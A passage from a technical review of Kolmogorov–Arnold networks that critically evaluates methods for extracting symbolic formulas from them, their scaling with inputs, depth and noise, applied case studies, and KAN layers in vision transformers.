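The second remedy, gated matching pursuit, saves some of that work. Every edge starts as a weighted mixture of all 25 functions, with weights learned during training. Pruning gradually cuts each mixture to a shortlist of five. The software then picks the function with the largest weight and runs the greedy test only on the shortlist.

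Sovrano and colleagues tried both remedies on ten Feynman equations, with up to 2,000 training points each. The networks had one hidden layer with two multiplication nodes and, by default, five addition nodes. For comparison, they also snapped the same networks edge by edge, the usual method. They repeated the greedy and edge-by-edge procedures with FastKAN, a variant that builds its edge functions from bell-shaped bumps instead of B-splines. The table gives the median squared error on test data as they varied network width, penalty strength and the number of pruning rounds. The errors are in each equation's own units, so they can be compared only within a row.

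| Feynman equation | Edge by edge, splines | Edge by edge, bumps | In context, splines | In context, bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.9.18, gravitation | 0.0992 | 0.00105 | 0.00025 | 0.00034 |
| I.10.7, relativistic mass | 0.0736 | 0.0452 | 0.0024 | 0.0013 |
| I.12.1, friction | 9.49 | 1.03 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| I.12.4, field of a charge | 0.00038 | 0.00033 | 0.00014 | 0.00015 |
| I.13.4, kinetic energy | 69.4 | 9.59 | 0.64 | 1.02 |
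| I.34.1, Doppler shift | 0.0188 | 0.0857 | 0.0027 | 0.0021 |
| II.6.15a, dipole field | 0.0026 | 0.0022 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| II.6.15b, dipole field | 0.00022 | 0.00007 | 0.00022 | 0.00017 |
| II.21.32, moving charge | 0.0011 | 0.00005 | 0.00003 | 0.00007 |
| II.34.29a, Bohr magneton | 0.00022 | 0.00003 | 0.00067 | 0.00049 |

In-context testing gave the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations. Its improvement over ordinary snapping was large and statistically clear on five of those: gravitation, relativistic mass, friction, kinetic energy and the Doppler shift. The type of curve also mattered. Replacing splines with bumps cut the error of edge-by-edge snapping by a factor of about 94 for gravitation, and edge-by-edge snapping with bumps beat every in-context method on three equations.

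Results also depended heavily on the random seed, which set both the network's starting values and the split of the data. On kinetic energy, across three seeds with all other settings fixed, edge-by-edge snapping had a mean error of 1,310 and a standard deviation of 2,210, compared with 0.74 and 0.39 for the greedy method. A single run of edge-by-edge snapping could therefore have produced a usable formula or one with a very large error.

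Gated matching pursuit was less reliable than the greedy method. At the default settings, every run failed on gravitation and kinetic energy, and some seeds failed on two other equations. Sovrano and colleagues think pruning removed good candidates before the weights had settled, so a gentler pruning schedule might make some of these runs succeed.

The comparison probably understates how well ordinary snapping works when it is done carefully. Each stage of training lasted only 200 steps, and the pykan tutorial shows that the ranking can fail badly when the curves are not yet accurate. Sovrano and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not give the methods equal computing time.

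More importantly, they measured test error and did not count how many formulas they recovered. The friction law, F = μN, is a product of two variables, and the networks could use multiplication nodes. The exact product with accurate constants would leave almost no error on data computed from the formula, but the best median test error was 0.021. Typical runs must have ended with either the wrong structure or poorly tuned constants. In-context testing also cannot settle near-ties, because two functions that agree on all the data give the whole network the same error.

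### Named functions from the start

*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, which first appeared in December 2025, presents S2KAN, a method that includes the named functions in training from the beginning. Each edge function is a sum of candidate terms, including functions such as x², sin x and log x, some simple waves or polynomials, and a full B-spline. Each term has a coefficient and a gate that switches it on or off.

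An on-off switch has no slope, so ordinary training cannot adjust it. During training, S2KAN replaces each switch with a random number between 0 and 1 and learns the probability that the number is above zero. After training, it keeps the terms for which that probability exceeds one half.

The training objective makes each term pay for itself. Apart from a tiny constant for numerical stability, it is

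½ log(MSE) + β·k·(log n)/(2n),

where MSE is the mean squared error, n the number of training examples, k the expected number of parameters in use and β the strength of the penalty. A named function counts as one parameter. A spline counts as 15 in these experiments. With n = 1,000 and β = 1, a named function has to cut the squared error by about 0.7% to be worth keeping, and a spline by about 10%. The spline remains available for shapes that the named functions cannot express.

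Bagrow and Bongard define symbolic fidelity as the share of a network's active edges that a short sum of named functions can reproduce. The sum must match the edge with an r² of at least 0.9999 under the strict tolerance, or at least 0.99 under the loose one. The loose tolerance is generous. In the pykan tutorial, before the extra training, nine wrong functions would have passed it on the last edge.

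Their main test with known formulas uses the first ten problems of the Nguyen benchmark, a standard set for symbolic regression. They trained each method on 1,024 noise-free points with ten random seeds, using three network shapes. The table gives results for five of the problems, for networks with three hidden addition nodes. Error is the median root-mean-square error on test data. Fidelity is the median at the strict tolerance, with at most two named functions per edge.

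| Target | KAN error | S2KAN error | KAN fidelity | S2KAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ + x² + x | 0.0006 | 0.0055 | 0% | 80% |
| sin(x²)cos(x) − 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0352 | 29% | 100% |
| log(x + 1) + log(x² + 1) | 0.0003 | 0.0196 | 8% | 100% |
| √x | 0.0004 | 0.0141 | 17% | 78% |
| 2 sin(x)cos(y) | 0.0055 | 0.0037 | 44% | 100% |

Across ten problems, three network shapes and six measures of fidelity, S2KAN had a higher median fidelity than standard KANs in 114 of 180 comparisons and tied in the other 66. But it was usually less accurate. Its error was below 1% of the target's standard deviation in 23 of the 30 combinations of problem and shape, compared with 29 for standard KANs.

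S2KAN can reach high fidelity without finding the right formula. Its library for these problems contained neither the logarithm nor the square root, so it could not have expressed the third and fourth targets in their original form. It still scored 100% and 78% on them, because combinations of other functions approximated the targets closely enough over the range of the data.

The scoring has the same weakness. When the network is a single edge that learns x³ + x² + x, both methods score 100%, although the scoring procedure is allowed only straight lines, squares and sines. No sum of two such terms equals a cubic, so the expression that scored 100% only approximates the function.

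The second target is more troubling because S2KAN had all the functions it needed. By a standard identity,

sin(x²)cos(x) = ½[sin(x² + x) + sin(x² − x)].

Two hidden nodes could hold x² + x and x² − x, and the outgoing edges could take the sines and add the constant −1. The network could therefore represent the exact formula using functions in the library, but S2KAN's median error was about 200 times that of the standard KAN. On the last target, which has an equally simple solution of this kind, S2KAN did slightly better than the standard KAN.

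S2KAN finds sin(x)/x in the example that Bagrow and Bongard illustrate, with a sine on one edge and a reciprocal on the other. They then removed the reciprocal from the library and trained five new networks. In three of them, one edge became a sine and the spline on the other learned 1/x, matching it with an r² above 0.9999. The best alternative they tried, 1/x², reached only about 0.998. Standard KANs never recovered the missing function on the same task. However, the researchers had helped the network considerably by supplying the product structure and the sine.

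Making a network easier to read can make it worse at reproducing a system's dynamics, as happened with a simulated ecosystem of plants, herbivores and carnivores. The true system is chaotic: nearby starting points drift apart, here at a rate of 0.00814. With β = 1, all the active edges of the median S2KAN network passed the loose fidelity test, and its error in predicting the next step was only 0.00027. But the median drift rate was about zero, so the typical model was no longer chaotic. Standard KANs had a median drift rate of 0.0067, though the rate varied widely between seeds. A user who checked only the formula and its one-step error would have missed the failure.

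### Choosing the depth

S2KAN can simplify the functions on the edges, but the user still has to choose the number of layers. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, study how to learn that number too. Their example is sin(x + y²), which needs a [2,1,1] network. They start from a [2,2,1,1] network, which has an extra node and an extra layer.

The standard KAN fitted the data fairly well, but none of its curves resembled any part of the formula. After the researchers added gates that can switch off whole edges, the first layer learned something close to x and y². The sine remained spread over the last two layers, and the gates could not shorten that chain of functions, only remove edges.

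Bagrow and Bongard tried two ways of learning a network's depth. Forward connections pass the inputs and the results of earlier layers directly to all later ones, so a network can bypass layers it doesn't need. Exits attach a separate output to every layer, and training determines which one is used. In the example, either method, combined with edge gates, produced a network of suitable depth.

The researchers tested all eight combinations of edge gates, forward connections and exits on the same ten Nguyen problems. Edge gates alone made the networks smaller than standard KANs, but less accurate on every problem. Networks that combined the gates with forward connections, exits or both were generally smaller and more accurate than the standard ones. To compare the trade-offs, the researchers calculated a score that is higher for networks with lower error, fewer edges and less nesting, scaled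 so that the best combination on each problem gets 1. Edge gates alone averaged 0.11 on the Nguyen problems, while the three combinations of gates with other features each averaged at least 0.99.

The pruning step in the 2024 procedure removes nodes and edges but leaves the number of layers unchanged, so a user whose network is too deep may get curves that no function library can match, however accurate the splines are. Bagrow and Bongard show that the right depth makes a compact, accurate network easier to learn, but they leave symbolic regression with these networks to future work and so don't show how often the right depth leads to the right formula.

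### Comparisons with other symbolic regression tools

To learn whether KANs are a good way to find formulas, one would have to compare them with programs built for that purpose. A leading one, PySR, uses genetic programming. It keeps a population of candidate formulas, changes and recombines them, and retains the best.

*Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) compares a KAN with PySR on a known law of particle physics. The Gell-Mann–Okubo formula gives the masses of related particles in terms of two quantum numbers, the isospin I and the hypercharge Y:

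M = a + bY + c[I(I + 1) − Y²/4].

The comparison uses the baryon octet, a family of eight particles that includes the proton and the neutron. From I and Y alone, PySR found

M = 80.0I² − 189.5Y + 1111.5,

with a root-mean-square error of 3.18 MeV. The KAN's error was 1.10 MeV. When PySR also received I², Y² and I(I + 1) as inputs, its error fell to 0.75 MeV, lower than the KAN's, but the paper again counts its formula as a failure to find the known form. In further tests on parts of the octet, PySR never produced a formula of the Gell-Mann–Okubo type, while the paper describes the KAN's results as consistently compact and physically meaningful.

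The verdict on PySR's first formula is harsher than the data justify. The eight particles have only four combinations of I and Y between them:

| Particles | I | Y | I(I + 1) − Y²/4 | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proton and neutron | ½ | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| Λ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Σ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ξ | ½ | −1 | ½ | ¼ |

The bracket in the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula equals 2I² in every row. PySR's formula therefore gives the same masses as a Gell-Mann–Okubo formula with c = 40. No measurement within the octet could distinguish the two formulas, but measurements of other families could. For the Δ particles (I = 3/2, Y = 1), the bracket is 3.5 and 2I² is 4.5.

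For the same reason, if PySR tuned its constants well, the true formula cannot fit the octet much better than PySR's does. The KAN's smaller error suggests that its model had freedom that the known formula lacks. So neither the errors nor the octet masses show that the KAN found the law and PySR did not. The reason to prefer the KAN's result is what physicists already know about the form of the answer.

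Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025) ran a broader test in *KAN-SR*. They built a complete symbolic regression program around KANs and evaluated it on a version of the Feynman equations with realistic ranges of values and, in some datasets, added irrelevant variables. They report that it recovered true equations, and call its recovery performance "competitive or superior" to that of established methods that another group had evaluated on the same benchmark.

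This is direct evidence about recovery, but for a much larger procedure than training a KAN and snapping it. The program can work through these steps, some of them optional:

1. Try a list of simple products and quotients, and stop if one fits.
2. Fit a KAN with a single layer, whose nodes may add or multiply.
3. Look for symmetries that reduce the number of variables, or for ways to split the problem into smaller ones, and start again on the parts.
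4. Transform the output, for example by taking its logarithm, and try again.
5. Fit deeper KANs if everything else has failed.

The third step uses tests from AI Feynman, an earlier symbolic regression program. For instance, if f(x, y) stays the same when both inputs increase by the same amount, it depends only on x − y, and the program can replace the two variables with one. A separate neural network, not the KAN, supplies the function values for these tests.

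Many Feynman equations are simple products or quotients, such as the friction law, so the first step could solve some of them before the program uses a KAN. To show what KANs contribute, one would have to replace them with another kind of curve fitter and run the program again.

Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez also use their own rule for near-ties. When they fit named functions to an edge, they can multiply each candidate's squared error by 5 for every unit of complexity, so a function one unit more complex has to cut the error to a fifth to win. They set the complexity values by hand and adjusted them during their experiments. This is a sensible way to build a tool, but values tuned on textbook physics may not suit data from another field.

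Neither study shows how often the ordinary pykan procedure finds the right formula. The evidence on that procedure consists of worked examples, some very successful, and measurements of error and fidelity on larger sets of problems.

### What a snapped formula supports when the truth is unknown

A snapped formula that predicts held-out data well is good evidence about the target's values over the range of those data, but on its own it is weak evidence about which formula produced them. To check whether other formulas fit as well, the user can snap the same edges to the second and third candidates on the list, retrain the constants, and keep every formula whose error is no larger than the measurement noise would explain. If only one formula remains, the evidence for it is stronger, because the data have ruled out at least the obvious alternatives.

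If several candidate formulas remain, the most useful place to measure next is where their predictions differ. With measurement errors of 0.01, x² and 200(1 − cos 0.1x) are indistinguishable between −1 and 1. Their difference grows roughly with the fourth power of x, reaching 0.032 at x = 2.5, more than three times the error. A few measurements there would distinguish them better than thousands between −1 and 1.

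Repeating the whole procedure with other seeds and network shapes is also worthwhile. If the formula changes each time, the user has no reason to believe any one version. Getting the same formula each time is encouraging, but all the runs use the same function library, so none of them will return a square root if the library lacks one.

The user can also check the formula against what is known from theory or experience. Bagrow and Bongard did this with measurements of concrete, which normally gets stronger with age. They varied the age in 181 recipes and looked for predicted losses of strength greater than 1 MPa. The median standard KAN predicted such a loss for 63.5% of the recipes, compared with 8.8% for S2KAN. The standard KANs still had slightly lower test error (4.90 MPa against 5.27), so test error alone would have favoured them.

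The S2KAN model that they examined in detail predicted strength from the logarithm of the concrete's age, using a straight line and two waves. Between day 3 and day 365, its main component kept rising but more and more slowly, as it should, although concrete isn't thought to harden in waves. As the researchers point out, nothing in those terms forces the strength to keep rising at greater ages, so the formula describes the first year of curing but gives no grounds for predicting strength many years later.

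## How extraction fares as problems grow

The clean recoveries described so far came from shallow networks trained on noise-free data from small problems, with few variables and a short underlying formula. Any of these conditions can fail on its own, and each failure makes extraction difficult in a different way.

### More inputs

Approximating a function usually gets much harder as the number of inputs grows, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. A grid with ten points along each axis has 100 points for two inputs and ten billion for ten. Liu and colleagues claim that KANs can avoid this problem for functions with a smooth KAN representation. Their error bound, C·G^(−(k+1)), has an exponent that doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so refining the grid shrinks the bound by the same factor with a hundred inputs as with two.

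But d can still affect the bound through the constant C, which depends on the representation. If the output is a plain sum of d curves and every spline is off by e, the output can be off by d·e. Going from 4 inputs to 64 would then multiply C by 16, and with cubic pieces, doubling G would make up for it. Functions that mix their inputs need more edges and layers, and the bound does not limit how fast C grows for them. Liu and colleagues' 100-variable test function is close to a plain sum. It is the exponential of an average of 100 squared sines, one per variable, and a [100,1,1] KAN can represent it exactly.

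In October 2026 Ni and colleagues published a theorem about what happens without the assumption of a smooth representation. They consider all functions on the d-dimensional unit cube whose values and partial derivatives up to order n never exceed 1 in size. Suppose that a single spline KAN architecture, with coefficients that may change from function to function, can approximate every one of them to within ε. Then its number of spline coefficients P satisfies

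P ≥ c·(ε₀/ε)^(d/(4n)) for ε ≤ ε₀,

where c depends only on k and ε₀ only on n. For n = 2 and ε = ε₀/16, the right-hand side is c·2^(d/2). The factor 2^(d/2) is 32 for ten inputs and about 10¹⁵ for a hundred. The result holds for any depth and any placement of the grid points.

The proof divides the cube into Nᵈ cells and puts a small smooth bump in some of them. Every pattern of bumps gives a function in the class, so the network must be able to reproduce all the patterns. An MLP with W parameters can do this for at most a constant times W² cells. A spline KAN with P coefficients converts into an MLP with at most a constant times P² parameters, so P⁴ must grow at least as fast as Nᵈ.

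This worst-case result covers only pure spline KANs, without the silu term or multiplication nodes. The threshold ε₀ is also small. For n = 2, the bumps in the proof force it below about 0.0003, and the theorem does not establish exponential growth at coarser accuracies. Most important for extraction, the hard functions are patchworks of bumps, and almost none of them can be described much more briefly than by listing the bumps. The theorem therefore has little bearing on data that follow a short formula.

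Dimension-free scaling is not a general property of KANs, as Liu and colleagues had conceded in principle. It is not unique to KANs either. For tree-shaped functions like the one Poggio and Liao considered, Ni and colleagues cite a 2017 result in which the number of units in a matching MLP grows only as (d − 1)·ε^(−2/n).

How the inputs interact may matter more than how many there are. Ni and colleagues trained networks on sums of terms that each apply a curve, such as a square or a sine, to a weighted mixture of s inputs. When the curves were squares and there were 16 inputs, KANs led MLPs strongly at moderate network sizes with s = 1. The lead shrank sharply once each term mixed several inputs. The smallest MLPs then generally beat the smallest KANs, though KANs led again at the largest size. Mixing also makes extraction longer. With s = 1, a 16-input target is a sum of 16 curves, while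 a sum of 64 terms that each mix all 16 inputs takes 1,088 edge functions if the network follows the formula term by term.

### Why a formula is harder to scale than a fit

If one edge function out of sixty is slightly wrong, the network's predictions are usually only slightly wrong, but a recovered formula has to be right on every edge. Suppose, purely for illustration, that snapping picks the right function on each edge with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that the whole formula is right is then 0.77 for 5 edges, 0.20 for 31 and 0.04 for 61. An even chance with 61 edges would require a success rate of 98.9% on each edge.

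Real edges are not independent. Sovrano and colleagues pointed out that a wrong function early in the network distorts the curves that come later. But repetition can help. In the 100-variable example, all the first-layer edges carry the same curve, so a user who recognises one has more or less recognised them all.

The number of edges can rise quickly with the number of inputs. A network of the theorem's shape, [n, 2n+1, 1], has (n + 1)(2n + 1) edges, which is 15 for two inputs, 66 for five and 378 for thirteen. Pruning may remove most of them, but only after the network has trained with all of them.

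*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* includes a comparison that separates network size from problem difficulty. Bagrow and Bongard trained standard KANs of three sizes on the same ten Nguyen targets and counted the active edges that matched a sum of at most two named functions under the strict tolerance. The figures are medians over the ten targets.

| Network | Edges, for one input | Test error | Edges that match |
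|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden nodes | 1 | 0.0001 | 100% |
| Three addition nodes | 6 | 0.0004 | 16.7% |
| Three addition nodes and one multiplication node | 9 | 0.0004 | 7.1% |

The error stayed tiny throughout, but the curves became unrecognisable because a larger network has more ways to divide the same function among its edges. The softly symbolified networks, which are trained to favour named functions, kept a median of 100% at all three sizes, but their errors were about ten times those of the standard KANs.

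### More depth

Depth lengthens the printed formula even when the number of edges stays modest. A [2,4,4,4,2] network, for example, has 48 edges. To write one of its outputs as a single expression, the software must substitute the expression for each hidden node into every edge that leaves it. The result contains 4 + 16 + 64 + 128 = 212 edge functions, although only 44 different ones contribute to that output. Naming the hidden nodes avoids the repetition but leaves the reader twelve intermediate quantities to interpret.

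Bagrow and Bongard used this shape for the Ikeda map, a chaotic system from optics. The map turns a point (x, y) into a new one, whose first coordinate is

1 + 0.9(x cos θ − y sin θ), with θ = 0.4 − 6/(1 + x² + y²).

The second coordinate has a similar form. The softly symbolified network predicted very well, with a median one-step error of 0.0032, compared with 0.0141 for a standard KAN. It also reproduced the rate at which nearby points drift apart almost exactly (0.5076 against 0.5081), although one of the ten runs settled into the wrong long-term behaviour.

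It was much less successful as a formula. The median network used about 110 terms, including splines on 13 edges, and no edge consisted of library functions alone. The last result is less bad than it looks, because the library held only two functions, and the polynomials and waves on other edges did not count as library functions. But the map's equations fit on two lines, and Bagrow and Bongard had chosen one of the library functions with those equations in mind. A stronger penalty reduced the number of edges with splines to six but raised the error to 0.0052.

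### More noise

When the data are noisy, even the correct formula won't fit to machine precision, so the user has to check whether it fits better than a close alternative by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the two formulas differ by δ on average (root mean square) and the measurements have independent, normally distributed errors of size σ. For the right formula to have the lower error about 98% of the time, the number of measurements N must be roughly

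N = 16(σ/δ)².

In the pykan tutorial, the version of the formula with a hyperbolic cosine in place of the square was off by about 0.001. Telling the two versions apart would take about 1,600 data points with measurement errors of 0.01 and about 160,000 with errors of 0.1, because the number of points needed is proportional to the square of the error size.

Large networks make this worse because each edge contributes less to the output. If a mistake on one edge changes the output by a tenth as much, N again grows a hundredfold. The formula for N also assumes that both candidates have already been identified, but the right one may never be found if the spline has fit the noise. Bagrow and Bongard saw their standard KANs overfit on measured data, so for both methods they held out a fifth of the training sample and kept the version of each network that best predicted the held-out data.

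### Formulas from applied work

The shortest formula here comes from hydrology. Liu, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Baseflow identification via explainable AI with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, used measurements from 378 river catchments in the United States. They wanted to predict baseflow, the steady part of a river's flow, as a share of precipitation. The only input was the aridity index φ, which compares how much water could evaporate with how much falls. Their search over network shapes settled on a single edge, and snapping it gave

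0.39 − 0.34 tanh(1.42φ − 0.82).

On test data, the new formula had a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.741, compared with 0.432 for the established formula. This measure is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The squared correlations were much closer, at 0.744 and 0.733. Correlation ignores errors of scale and offset, so most of the gain seems to have come from better constants, and rescaling the established formula would probably have achieved most of it.

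The choice of tanh is also weakly supported. Five library functions, including the exponential and the fourth power, matched the learned curve with r² between 0.9986 and 0.9993. The data scatter so widely that the formula leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained. Liu, Roy and colleagues prefer tanh partly because it is bounded, as the water balance is, but a decaying exponential with an offset also levels off in dry catchments. They do not report the network's accuracy before snapping, though snapping probably reduced it only slightly because the match to the curve was so close.

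With five inputs, snapping reduced accuracy far more. *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* deals with catastrophe bonds, which repay investors unless disaster losses pass a threshold. The prices are simulated, and a standard approximation supplies most of each price, so the KAN learns only the remaining correction. The ten best networks had validation R² between 0.749 and 0.783 before snapping. After snapping, the highest R² was 0.589, and three networks fell to about zero, including the one that had been the most accurate.

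The selected formula has a linear part and one term with the cumulative normal distribution, with thirteen constants in all. After a final round of training, it accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the correction on test data (R² = 0.042). Its average price error on 90,000 unseen examples was still only 0.483%, compared with 0.403% for the KAN before snapping and 0.378% for an MLP. The paper reasonably argues that price error is what matters for pricing, but the error is low mostly because the underlying approximation is good, not because the formula explains the correction.

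The formula is at least short enough to examine for flaws. For an average bond, the argument of the normal distribution function is 9.2, where the function is practically 1. The term is therefore constant for most bonds, which makes the correction a linear function of the inputs. The term matters only for bonds with low thresholds, few coupons and long maturities. Snapping also smoothed the model. As interest rates rose, the formula's prices fell steadily, as true prices must, whereas the unsnapped KAN's prices wavered.

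Bagrow and Bongard report edge counts for larger problems, using four sets of real measurements. The counts are medians over 30 fits of the softly symbolified networks. An edge in the "no spline" column may contain sine and cosine waves of fixed frequency as well as library functions.

| Data | Shape | All edges | Active | Library functions only | No spline | R² | R² of standard KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
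| Aerofoil noise | [5,5,1] | 30 | 26 | 6 | 23 | 0.912 | 0.911 |
| Concrete strength | [13,32,1] | 448 | 61 | 25 | 61 | 0.894 | 0.915 |
| Power plant output | [4,5,1] | 25 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 0.937 | 0.932 |
| Superconductor temperature | [5,5,1] | 30 | 16 | 6 | 14 | 0.682 | 0.696 |

On the concrete data, training removed 387 of 448 edges and every spline, and lowered R² by 0.021. The typical network is therefore a closed formula, although fewer than half of its edges use library functions alone. The formula has about 75 terms, each with its own coefficient, arranged as 16 outer functions that each act on a sum of roughly three inner ones. An engineer could check any single term but would struggle to understand the whole formula. Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge that a network can score 100% on their measure of fidelity and still produce a cumbersome expression.

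### Training cost

Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that KANs usually trained about ten times more slowly than MLPs with the same number of parameters, partly because modern processors work best when they apply one function to many values at once. A workshop paper from the same year, *Understanding the Limitations of B-Spline KANs*, compared the two on computer vision and scientific problems and concluded that KANs are unsuitable for deep learning because they require more computation and perform worse on real-world tasks.

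Later designs avoid the slow spline recursion. FastKAN, the variant with bell-shaped bumps, keeps a separate curve on each edge. PowerMLP, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025 as an efficient version of a KAN, instead uses an MLP-type network with powers of the ReLU. Ni and colleagues note that it can represent a spline KAN without increasing the number of nonzero parameters. But switching to an MLP for speed removes the separate curve on each edge that extraction needs.

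Training time is no longer much of an obstacle for the networks in the table above. Bagrow and Bongard trained standard KANs for 5,000 passes through the data on a single processor thread. The median time was 2.8 minutes for the aerofoil network and 4.7 minutes for the concrete network, which has 15 times as many edges. The softly symbolified networks took about 1.6 times as long to train but usually made predictions faster, because the software could skip the terms that training had switched off. The softly symbolified concrete network made 256 predictions in 0.11 milliseconds, compared with 3.4 for the standard one.

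Searching for functions can take longer than training the network. At 2,500 training steps per edge, Sovrano and colleagues' greedy method would need about 150,000 steps for 61 edges, and each step also takes longer in a larger network. Faster code shortens the search but does not change how its running time grows with network size.

### Targets with no short formula

As an extreme case, Ni and colleagues gave the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits random labels, so that no rule connects image and label. Spline KANs with up to 500,000 parameters learned only 19.4% of the labels, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, while MLPs within the same parameter limit learned all of them. On a target like this, the KAN fails at the fitting stage, before anyone tries to replace its splines with symbolic functions.

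Most scientific data fall somewhere between a law and a random table. Defenders of KANs can argue that a partly symbolic network may still be informative, because a scientist can learn how one variable acts without having a formula for everything. Bagrow and Bongard offer some evidence for this from 92 sets of aerofoil measurements in which the noise clearly fell at frequencies above its peak. The median softly symbolified network reproduced the decline, without rising again by more than 1 decibel, in 94.6% of them, compared with 70.1% for standard KANs. But the two methods also differed in their training losses and penalties, so the named functions may not explain the improvement.

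Bagrow and Bongard also traced individual responses through the network. In one example from the power plant, a falling polynomial of temperature feeds into a rising curve, so the predicted output drops as the air gets warmer. They chose this branch because it is easy to read, but it accounts for only 0.92 of the 6.25 megawatts by which the model's prediction falls. In the concrete-strength example, the main branch accounts for a larger share, 14.2 of the 24.7 megapascals of strength that the model predicts the concrete will gain between day 3 and day 365.

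If the readable part of a network is to support a claim about the system itself, it should account for most of the response in question, and the researcher should select it by a rule fixed in advance. It should also reappear when training starts from other random seeds, and it should yield a prediction that others can check on new data and could not have obtained as easily from an MLP.

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Network for Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, meet part of this standard without snapping any learned function to a symbolic formula. They train a separate KAN to predict each gene's activity from the activity of the others. If a gene's predicted activity rises with another gene's activity, they infer that the other gene activates it, and if it falls, that the other gene inhibits it. They decide whether to keep a link by how often its slope stands out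 from the rest across the cells. On simulated cells with known regulatory links, their method's AUROC was 5.4% to 28.4% higher than that of the next-best method that also identifies the direction of the effect. AUROC is a standard measure of how well a method ranks true links above false ones.

This is useful information from an unsnapped KAN, and Tong and colleagues could check it against the right answer. But the interpretation doesn't use the edge functions. With seven genes, each predictor already has 793 of them, and nobody looks at their curves. Any smooth network provides slopes, so repeating the procedure with an MLP would show whether the KAN architecture contributed anything.

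## KAN layers inside transformers

A transformer turns text or an image into a sequence of tokens, such as word fragments or image patches, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's numbers separately. This block is an MLP with one hidden layer, so a KAN with the same number of inputs and outputs can replace it without changing the rest of the layer.

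In 2024, Liu and colleagues used transformers to illustrate the drawbacks of MLPs, which they said hold almost all of a transformer's parameters outside the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers) and are usually harder to interpret than attention. In the usual design, the share is closer to two thirds. For example, a layer of width 768 with 3,072 hidden nodes has about 4.7 million weights in the MLP and 2.4 million in attention. Liu and colleagues left open whether tasks such as language modelling have a suitable KAN representation and whether training would find it.

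### The size of a literal swap

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has blocks of this size, and so does the base version of the Vision Transformer (ViT), which classifies images. A KAN of shape [768, 3072, 768] has

768·3,072 + 3,072·768 = 4,718,592

edge functions. With G = 5 and k = 3, each needs eight spline coefficients, or about 37.7 million for the block. Both models have twelve layers, so the full swap takes 56.6 million edge functions and 453 million coefficients. The whole of GPT-2 small has only 124 million parameters.

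Viewing every curve at one plot per second, without a break, would take 655 days. The curves would also be harder to interpret than those of a small scientific KAN, because the block's inputs are unlabelled numbers whose meaning emerged during training, rather than measured quantities such as speed.

*Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer* (Yang and Wang, 2024) describes the results of putting standard KAN layers into the ViT and proposes a design that needs less computation, the Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer (KAT). The conference version (Yang and Wang, 2025) compares both with ordinary transformers on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly. In the table, DeiT is the ViT architecture with a better training recipe.

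| Size | ViT | DeiT | ViT with standard KANs | KAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 72.7 | 72.2 | 64.9 | 74.6 |
| Small | 78.8 | 79.8 | 62.9 | 81.2 |
| Base | 79.1 | 81.8 | Training failed | 82.3 |

The standard KANs were far less accurate than the MLPs despite having more than twice as many parameters, and the small KAN was less accurate than the tiny one. The base version had 199.8 million parameters, fewer than half of the 453 million coefficients counted above for a full swap, so it must have used narrower blocks or simpler curves.

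### Sharing functions between edges

Yang and Wang blame the failure on three things: B-splines run slowly on graphics processors, every edge needs its own function, and the usual starting values let signals grow or shrink from layer to layer. Their replacement, the group-rational KAN (GR-KAN), computes each output as

y_j = Σ_i w_{j,i} F_{g(i)}(x_i),

where g(i) is the group that input i belongs to. All the inputs in a group share one learned function, a ratio of polynomials:

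F(x) = (a₀ + a₁x + … + a₅x⁵) / (1 + |b₁x + … + b₄x⁴|).

The absolute value keeps the denominator from reaching zero. One evaluation takes 21 arithmetic operations, compared with 204 for a cubic B-spline with G = 3.

With eight groups per layer and two GR-KAN layers in each of its 12 blocks, the base model has 8·2·12 = 192 learned curves instead of 56.6 million, few enough for a person to look at in a few minutes. But each edge keeps its own weight w_{j,i}, so 56.6 million weights remain, and edges in the same group differ only in these weights. The layer is an MLP with learned functions on its inputs, the design that came up in the dispute over splines. Yang and Wang call it "a specialized MLP". The physics paper *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2024) describes a similar design, GroupKAN, as a normal MLP with learnable activation functions.

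The KAT starts out behaving like an MLP. Yang and Wang initialise the first function in each block to approximate the identity, which leaves its input unchanged, and the second to approximate silu. They can therefore copy the weights of a trained ViT into a KAT and continue training, which raises the base model's accuracy to 82.8%. With random starting coefficients, the tiny model reached only 53.2%.

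The fairest baseline is DeiT, because the KAT mostly follows its training recipe. The KAT's lead over DeiT shrinks as the models get larger, from 2.4 percentage points to 1.4 and then 0.5. Much of the gain seems to come from learned activation functions in general. When Yang and Wang gave the tiny ViT's ordinary MLPs a learned rational activation, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.6%, about halfway to the KAT's 74.6%.

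The main experiments measure accuracy and compute, and do not prune a KAT or snap its functions. Snapping would add little, because each function is a ratio of polynomials, which is already a formula. Anyone could write out a trained KAT as one expression, but it would contain all 56.6 million feed-forward weights, just as an ordinary transformer's formula would contain all of its own.

### The hidden cost of sharing

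Yang and Wang calculate that the base KAT needs only about 1% more arithmetic than the ViT. In *FlashKAT*, Raffel and Chen (2025) timed the two on a modern graphics processor. A training step took 102 times as long for the tiny KAT as for the ViT, 123 times as long for the small KAT and 116 times as long for the base KAT.

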